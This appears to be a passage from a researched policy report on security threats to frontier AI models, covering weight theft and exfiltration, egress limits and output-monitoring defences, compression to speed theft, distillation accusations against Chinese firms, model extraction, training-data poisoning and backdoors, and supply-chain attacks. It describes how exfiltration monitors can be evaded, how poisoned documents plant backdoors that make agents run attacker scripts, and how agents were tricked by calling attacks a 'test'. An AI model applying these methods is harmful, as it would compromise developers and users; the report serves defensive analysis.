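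Nine techniques score 1 for OC3, although RAND gives the total as eight in its text. They include planting a job candidate, reading signals that leak from hardware, breaking into tamper-resistant chips and taking over a building by military force. Armed break-ins also score 1, which is surprising because RAND's example, a raid on a Chicago data centre, looks like ordinary robbery. Attackers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. However, reading encrypted weights on a stolen server is much harder than stealing the server.

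Each score estimates the chance that a technique at least brings the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance that the attacker steals them. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance that all three work is about 34%. The scores are also for a typical company with only basic security, and most frontier developers presumably do better. However, a determined gang can try another technique when one fails, and RAND warns that its list probably omits some attacks.

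The scores are also more than two years old. RAND gives a gang only a 20% to 40% chance of getting in through a vendor that has access to the target's information, and an amateur no more than 20%. The Mythos group reportedly used a contractor's login, which suggests that these estimates are now too low, although the group gained the use of a model, not its weights. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans at hacking. If agents now let novices carry out cyberattacks, as the title suggests, the OC1 and OC2 scores are out of date as well. According to the study, future tests probably need active defenders who can spot and counter an attack.

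### Insiders need fewer steps

RAND gives OC3 a single score for each technique, based on whichever member of the group is best at it, so the table doesn't show what an insider could do alone. An employee who can already read the weights doesn't need to trick colleagues or buy a zero-day. Their main problem is getting a copy out of the building or off the network.

The risk of theft therefore depends heavily on how many people can copy the weights. Most staff who work with a model only need to run, test or change it, and a company can let them do so through software that doesn't allow them to read the whole weights file. RAND considers this one reason weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which many engineers have to know and can remember.

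People other than researchers may have the most dangerous access. RAND's experts worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass the normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of those people work in departments with little technical knowledge, so they could be easier for an outsider to fool. Leftover copies are another weakness, because training a model produces intermediate versions and researchers may make temporary copies and forget them. An insider is more likely than an outsider to know where these copies are.

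### Why size protects weights

A model's weights can be a trillion numbers, far too many for anyone to memorise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "size defense", and note that research ideas, which a spy can memorise, lack it. The size of the weights makes theft slow or conspicuous, but not impossible.

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Transferring it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have, takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so an attacker who starts on a Friday night could finish long before anyone looks at the logs.

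Now suppose the company imposes an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the protected network in a given period. At 100 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 10 days even if the thief uses the whole allowance and leaves none for customers. If the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finishing unnoticed.

The limit on outgoing data can't be zero, because a model that serves customers has to send them answers. Data centres that run models often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A thief who controls one of their servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

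Rinberg and colleagues group thefts by how long they take. The fastest are over before anyone can respond, perhaps because the thief takes a small piece from each of many servers at once. If a theft takes days or weeks, the company's security team has time to step in. If it takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief has all of it.

Their own defence aims to force thieves into the slowest group. A trusted machine repeats the model's work and flags words that the model would have been unlikely to choose. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight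 exfiltration* that such checks can reduce the amount of hidden information but not eliminate it.

These measures protect only against theft over the network. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, so an insider who can connect one to the right machine can avoid an egress limit.

### Compressing the weights first

Companies often compress their models to make them cheaper to run, typically to between a quarter and a half of their original size. They rarely go much further because the model has to keep working. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can compress a model much further, even if this damages it badly, and repair it with some extra training after getting it out.

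The paper assumes the attacker has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the weights unencrypted. It also assumes that the attacker is not an insider who could carry the weights out on a USB drive, and that the company inspects its outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights in the model's answers to fake customer accounts. The paper also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

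The researchers' method replaces groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. They tried it on two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family, which normally use 16 bits per parameter. They measured the loss of accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after repair |
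| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model did best, losing only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of its original size. The training that repaired it used a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the model's abilities came from the stolen weights, not the repair.

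The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, perhaps partly because its repair used only 50 million tokens. Still, this loss makes it hard to accept the paper's claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" as a general result. The paper's highest figure, 160-fold for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked. They did find signs that larger models compress better, which would be bad news for frontier developers if this holds.

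To estimate the time a theft would take, the paper uses a simple formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here T is the number of days, M the size of the model in bits, and c the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If p is the chance of detection on any one day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

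The paper applies this formula to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each. It assumes that the thieves use 200,000 fake accounts and that hidden weights can make up a tenth of the data in the model's answers. If the service sends users text and one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and under four days with 32-fold compression. If it sends only text, the theft would take more than 16 years without compression and about six months with it.

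Some of these assumptions favour the thief. Running 200,000 accounts unnoticed would be hard for a criminal gang, and the assumed chance of detection is only 0.1% a day, no matter how active the thief is. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, and the smaller Qwen2 model lost 8 points even with slightly more bits than that. But the formula's main result holds whatever the numbers are, which is that halving the size of the file halves the time needed to steal it.

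At 1.15 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would shrink from 1 terabyte to about 144 gigabytes. The reduction is sevenfold rather than fourteenfold because the example started with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16.

| | Original (1 terabyte) | Compressed (144 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| At 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 1.4 days |
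| Chance of escaping notice under the daily limit, if detection is 10% likely each day | 35% | 86% |

An egress limit that seemed safe therefore gives defenders little more than a day. A company could lower the limit or combine it with checks on the model's answers. If those checks limited the thief to 0.5% of the daily 100 gigabytes, even the compressed file would take about 288 days to steal.

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by only 3% to 10%. They also tried repeatedly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They could easily undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

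The researchers favored a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark can't stop a theft, and it helps only if the company obtains the stolen copy, which is likely if the thief publishes the weights but unlikely if a gang runs them in private.

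Most gangs would probably still find it harder to reach the weights than to get them out. Rinberg and colleagues assume attackers who can spend a long time inside a well-run data centre, and designed their defence mainly for companies that want to go beyond protection against criminals. Compression matters more to a gang that has already reached the weights by luck, because it gives the company less time to react.

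### What a gang could do with stolen weights

The obvious use of stolen weights is to run the model without safeguards or monitoring. The weights have to fit in the memory of specialised chips. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, a common number for one server, hold about 1.1 terabytes, so the trillion-parameter model would only just fit. A gang that can't buy such a server can rent one, but that leaves payment records and lets the cloud company cut the gang off. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $10,000 would pay for about two billion tokens. A gang would probably pay more per token, because its machines would sit idle much of the time. Repairing a heavily compressed model takes more hardware than running one, as well as skill in training models.

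Cost wouldn't stop a well-funded gang from stealing a model, but the gang may have little reason to when it can use models that are already available. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports that the Russian-speaking operators of the Aurora ransomware used Cursor's commercial coding agent in attacks on seven companies after telling it that the work was a test. Free open-weight models are only some months behind the most advanced models. Stealing a model for private use makes sense mainly if it can do something that no available model can, as Anthropic feared Mythos could.

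Selling the weights avoids the hardware problem but creates others. A legitimate company that bought them would risk prosecution and a ruinous lawsuit. A criminal buyer would want proof that the file was genuine, and either side could resell it. A foreign government would have the most money and the least fear of American courts. Selling to one might be the most harmful outcome, but most gangs would find such a sale difficult and dangerous to arrange.

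Extortion suits gangs better because they already know how to do it, and the developer is an obvious target for a ransom demand. They may not even need the whole model, since a fragment that is useless for running it could still be enough to convince the developer that they have the rest. A developer that pays must rely on the gang's promise, because it can't check whether the gang has deleted every copy.

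Gangs can also extort a developer without stealing the weights. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes malicious software built to destroy AI model files. *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление* (Antipov, 2026) reports that victims lose months of training and spend $500,000 on recovery. A backup that the attackers can't reach protects against this kind of attack, but a model's size does not.

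Recent breaches also suggest that criminals prefer to steal things that are easier to sell than weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in October 2026 a well-known gang stole billing information and access credentials from Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. Later that month an intruder reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider and took datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase is broad enough to include weights, but Fireworks did not report that any were stolen.

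Publishing a model's weights earns a thief no money, but LLaMA and the Mistral model both became public this way. Publication is the most likely choice for a hobbyist or an idealistic employee, who needs no hardware to run the model because other people will run it on their own. A gang seems more likely to extort the victim than to publish or sell the weights. Extortion may still lead to publication, because gangs commonly publish what they have stolen when a victim refuses to pay, partly to frighten future victims.

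## Can a model be copied without breaking in?

A company can imitate a rival's model without copying its weights by training its own model on the rival model's answers, a technique called distillation. The US government has accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Whether distillation breaks the law is less clear than it is for stealing weights.

### How distillation works

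The copier starts with prompts covering whatever it wants its own model to learn, such as fixing faults in software. It needs a great many, so it usually has a program write variations. It sends these to the stronger model, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running any code to see if it works. It then trains its own model to predict the saved answers piece by piece, much as that model first learned from web text. After enough examples, its model tends to answer new questions in a way similar to the stronger model.

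Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, distinguishes this kind of copying from the original "knowledge distillation", which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. There, the second model learned from the probabilities the first model assigned to each possible answer, whereas a customer of a commercial chatbot usually sees only the words it produces.

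Besides answers, a copier can ask a model for explanations and grades. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response. A model trained on such explanations learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The same accounts had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the copier's model can improve without imitating Claude's wording.

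Distillation saves a good deal of research and expert labour, but the copier still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from. The copy picks up little of any ability the copier didn't ask the original about, and it is usually weaker than the original. Anthropic warns that distilled models probably lose the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a copier has little reason to collect examples of the original refusing requests, but Anthropic didn't report testing any distilled models. If Anthropic is right, criminals and extremists benefit whenever a copier publishes its model's weights.

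Researchers have also used a model's public interface to recover some of the actual parameters. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, trace this field to a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues. One of its simplest targets was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can reverse the last step:

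ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant b. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, and 101 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them all. Large language models have far more parameters, in many layers, and no such shortcut exists for the whole model. But in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using details about probabilities that the interface returned. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. Distillation doesn't need those details, so developers can't prevent it in the same way.

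### The evidence against six Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 700 each, which a busy genuine customer could easily match. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

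Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, other technical traces and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports tighter limits on selling chips to China. However, Just Security recounts that OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In later testimony to the committee, Mahmood quoted OpenAI's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

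The government's most detailed account is the joint advisory on Chinese distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued on September 8. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

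| Company | What the agencies say it extracted | Period given | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, writing, legal work, agentic functions (carrying out tasks in several steps) | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Software engineering, mathematics | Since at least mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reasoning, software engineering | Late 2025 | Over 13 million |
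| Alibaba | Software engineering, customer service, image creation | Late 2025 | None reported |
| StepFun | Coding, agentic functions | Late 2025 to early 2026 | None reported |
| Z.AI | Step-by-step reasoning | By mid-2026 | None reported |

The agencies describe "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide where a request comes from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another, and they checked the quality of the answers for signs that the provider was tampering with them. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

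The advisory gives few numbers and little evidence that outsiders can test, and some of its details don't fit together. It states that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The models they list for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and train on. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are under 1% of Anthropic's total, which seems low if distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy, although it may have relied more on other companies' models.

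The claim about Moonshot is the most disputed. In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers replied that the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The September advisory repeats the accusation but doesn't specify how much Fable data Moonshot took. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can both innovate and distil.

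DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed covered them in February. The Chinese government did respond to the advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "self-reliance", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry also called them groundless and defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

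### Are these companies non-state actors?

The agencies judge that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory presents this awareness as an inference and gives no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated anything. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing, which would put the government's role between awareness and direction.

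On this evidence, the companies are best treated as commercial rivals. They had an obvious business reason to distil the models, and the methods described (proxies, shared subscriptions and false accounts) require money and organisation but no state powers. A government that knows about the distillation and does nothing still helps the companies, because they have little to fear from their own police.

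Other ties to the state complicate this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese models that state policy and capital support China's strategy of spreading open-weight models abroad. An annex covers Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and the Chinese military's cyber force. Z.AI may therefore be the hardest of the six to call non-state, though a company with military ties can still distil for ordinary commercial reasons.

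### Why many small accounts are hard to catch

Many proposed defences monitor each account separately and raise an alarm when one behaves oddly. Schwarzer and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts. The attack targeted a small program that recognises handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. The program was protected by PRADA, a defence that checks whether the differences between an account's successive queries follow the bell-shaped pattern typical of ordinary use. PRADA needs at least 50 queries from an account before it can run this test.

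The attacker had 2,500 queries to make. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attack queries the defence caught.

| Attacker | What the defence watched | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One client | Each client separately | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients taking turns | Each client separately | No correct alarms | 0% |
| 400 clients taking turns | All clients together | 100% | 83.1% |
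| 400 clients, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | All clients together | 1.0% | 99.3% |

When the attack was spread across 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, too few for the defence to begin its analysis. Pooling the traffic revealed the attack again, until the attacker hid it among harmless queries. The defence then still flagged nearly every attack query, but about 99 of every 100 alarms were false. (The paper gives the precision as 1.0% in its results and below 1% in its conclusion.) Attack queries made up 1% of the traffic, so the defence was no better at separating attackers from customers than one that flagged every query.

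To hide this way, an attacker must send 99 harmless queries for each useful one. Paying for all of them would be prohibitively expensive with a frontier model. The proxy networks that Anthropic described avoid most of this cost because their other customers supply and pay for the harmless traffic.

Distillation of language models may still be detectable despite this result. The defender of a digit classifier can examine little besides the statistics of the queries, but an AI company can also read the prompts and compare payment details. Anthropic says it caught distillation campaigns by noticing tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, spread across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Schwarzer and colleagues also recommend examining what the queries are meant to extract.

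### What developers can do about it

The agencies advise AI companies to look for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. They also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread across several services may look harmless to each. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't specify who would organise the comparison among competitors, or what legal protection the participants would have.

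The agencies' most contentious advice is to alter the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. A company might shorten the reasoning, vary the style or reach the same answer by a different correct route, to make the data less useful for training. Secrecy is necessary because a distiller who knew of the change would switch accounts. The agencies would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company would first have to recognise who these people are. If it mistook a genuine customer for a distiller, that customer would be paying for worse answers without knowing it.

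Anthropic has tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters exploited most. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that help extract Claude's reasoning.

These measures may be having some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) partly attributes delays in releasing models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. But new American limits on the use of overseas data centres came at the same time and may matter more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown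 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Only nine days earlier, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described Chinese use of distillation as broadening.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. American companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and Toner says outside researchers' use of it is largely seen as legitimate if they aren't building a commercial competitor. The accused companies were building competitors, and the agencies say they broke the developers' terms of use to do it.

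American AI companies allege theft, but CyberScoop notes that they also face lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations for training on their work without permission. Beijing has also accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). A developer that defends learning from other people's text can't easily argue that learning from its own model's text is wrong in itself, so its better argument is that the copiers used false accounts and broke promises.

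Breach of contract is therefore the most natural claim, but it usually falls under state law, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in China. If a proxy service opened the accounts, the Chinese company may never have agreed to the terms.

Existing federal law offers no easy alternative. Copyright generally requires a human author, so it protects few of a model's answers. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, and a developer would struggle to argue that answers it sells to any customer are secret. The developer would have a stronger case if a distiller manipulated the model into outputting reasoning that it had deliberately hidden. The federal computer-fraud statute covers unauthorised access, so it might apply to someone who uses false identities to return after a ban. The case against a customer who only breaks the terms of use is much weaker.

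The executive branch can act without proving theft in court. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell it, and the president can impose financial sanctions. In an April memo to federal agencies, the White House accused actors mostly based in China of distillation, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House's plan to respond would worry Chinese developers. Zhou wrote that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress on November 15 to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

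Most of these measures target identifiable foreign companies that need American technology. They would do little against an anonymous group that distils a model through stolen accounts. Against an American start-up, a developer would mostly rely on closing the accounts and suing, though an American court could enforce the judgment.

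## Can outsiders corrupt the data and software that models are built from?

Outsiders can tamper with a model without entering the developer's network, because developers use outside material such as web text, free software packages and model files published by others. Researchers have used planted text to give small models hidden, harmful behaviour. In the attacks documented in 2025 and 2026, criminals mostly tampered with software and model downloads instead, usually to steal passwords.

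### Getting text into the training data

A model learns by predicting its training text, whatever that text contains, so an attacker can write documents that pair a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, with some behaviour. If the attack works, the model gains a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Developers are unlikely to notice because nobody can read billions of documents, and the finished model passes its tests unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

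The attacker must first get the documents into the training data. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint publication with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes two cheap methods. One, called split-view poisoning, exploits datasets that are lists of web links, where each developer downloads the linked content anew. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can put new content at the old addresses. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one image dataset, so even an amateur at OC1 on RAND's scale could afford it.

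The other method, frontrunning, works because Wikipedia publishes copies of itself twice a month at known times. An attacker adds false text to pages just before a copy is made, so the text is copied before volunteers can remove it. By one estimate, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

An attacker may be able to plant text in training data without owning a website or editing an encyclopedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that public discussion pages, where anyone can post, are a feasible route. They criticise earlier studies for ignoring the filtering that developers apply to collected web pages, and they developed a way to estimate how much planted text survives it.

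### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, poisoning larger models would take an impractical amount of text, because they train on more data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

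Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection.

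Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so about 0.00016% of its training data was poisoned, or one token in 620,000. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for a hypothetical training set of 15 trillion tokens.

| Size of training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
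| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

The study didn't test anything close to 15 trillion tokens, so we don't know whether 250 documents would still be enough. Producing gibberish is also more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. They didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. When they taught another model to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. An ordinary quality filter should also catch long runs of random tokens.

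They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage when a model learns from a much smaller set of examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This stage may be easier for an insider to reach, since developers often buy the examples from outside contractors. A supplier as large as Mercor is unlikely to know all its experts well. But there is much less research on how practical it is to infiltrate contractors than on how practical it is to poison web pages.

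### A backdoor that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put the models through the later training, using clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, one memorised command is enough to make the agent do almost anything.

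The researchers wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some were transcripts in which an assistant encountered the trigger and ran the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker planting it.

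The table shows how often the prose documents worked after all training ended. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | "anthropic" in a file path | Rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look stronger than it would in a single encounter. A 92.7% success rate over 32 tries means that a single try succeeds at least 8% of the time on average, which is still alarming for an agent that many people use every day.

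The transcripts did much worse, reaching only 3.2% with file paths and 0% with the rare string in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habitual response but doesn't correct what the model has learned as fact. If so, the poison that is harder to spot is also more effective.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Developers also can't simply search for the trigger and block it, because blocking ordinary file paths would make the agent useless.

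However, this attack took far more poison than the gibberish one, with a 0.1% share amounting to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. The two studies together therefore don't show that 250 web pages can take over a company's computers. But Hu and colleagues didn't try smaller amounts of poison with the file-path trigger, which was about nine times as effective at the full amount. The attack also grew stronger with model size, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test this. They also don't know how an extra stage of training on high-quality data, now common at large developers, would affect the attack.

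A gang could have an AI model write the half a million documents, as the researchers did. But the gang would then have to wait months for someone to train and release a model, without knowing whether its text had survived filtering. A defender who noticed the attack could also block the web address. Tampering with a package, as in the LiteLLM attack, is a much quicker way to make money. Data poisoning seems better suited to a patient attacker who wants to damage a particular company.

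### Tampered software packages

Training code relies on many packages written by other people, and these packages usually run with the same permissions as the developer's own code. A malicious package could change the training data after the developer has checked it, or swap the weights as the computer saves them. Few people read every update, and the resulting model might look normal.

On April 30, 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular package for organising the code that trains models. They had taken over its publisher's account, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026). The malicious code in versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 gathered developers' credentials and published further infected packages. The official notice, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), also says that the releases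 appeared to harvest credentials. Sonatype, which sells protection against such attacks, warned that anyone who had downloaded them had probably already been harmed.

None of these reports describes a change to a model, but the attackers could still use the stolen credentials to alter one later. TeamPCP stole credentials first and used them afterward. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, describes this as the current pattern in Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* (2026).

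Other attackers earn people's trust first. Rick Anthony, who manages a code-scanning product at Amazon, told Defense One that they publish useful packages and behave like good members of the community before adding anything harmful (*Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, 2026). AI agents make it easier to keep up a convincing record of contributions. Some of the malicious code runs only when a user's prompt contains a typo, or after someone adds another piece of code later, so a reviewer who checks the package before then may find nothing wrong. Anthony also expects attackers to plant evidence to persuade AI reviewers that a package is safe. In the same article, Amazon's security chief was most worried about China and Russia, but attackers could use all of these methods without a government's help.

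### Model files that others build on

A published model can harm the people who download it in two ways. Some older file formats, such as pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The weights can also contain a backdoor, which any model built from them may inherit. Verma and Patel explain in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that such a backdoor is a statistical pattern spread through the weights, so reading the code or listing the software components reveals almost nothing about it.

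Companies that adapt open-weight models instead of training their own are the most exposed. Frontier developers are less likely to inherit a backdoor, but their researchers also download other people's models, sometimes onto computers that store valuable passwords.

In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported finding malicious code in the pickle files of two models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. The site's scanner missed them because they used an unusual form of compression. They looked more like a trial run than an attack on particular victims.

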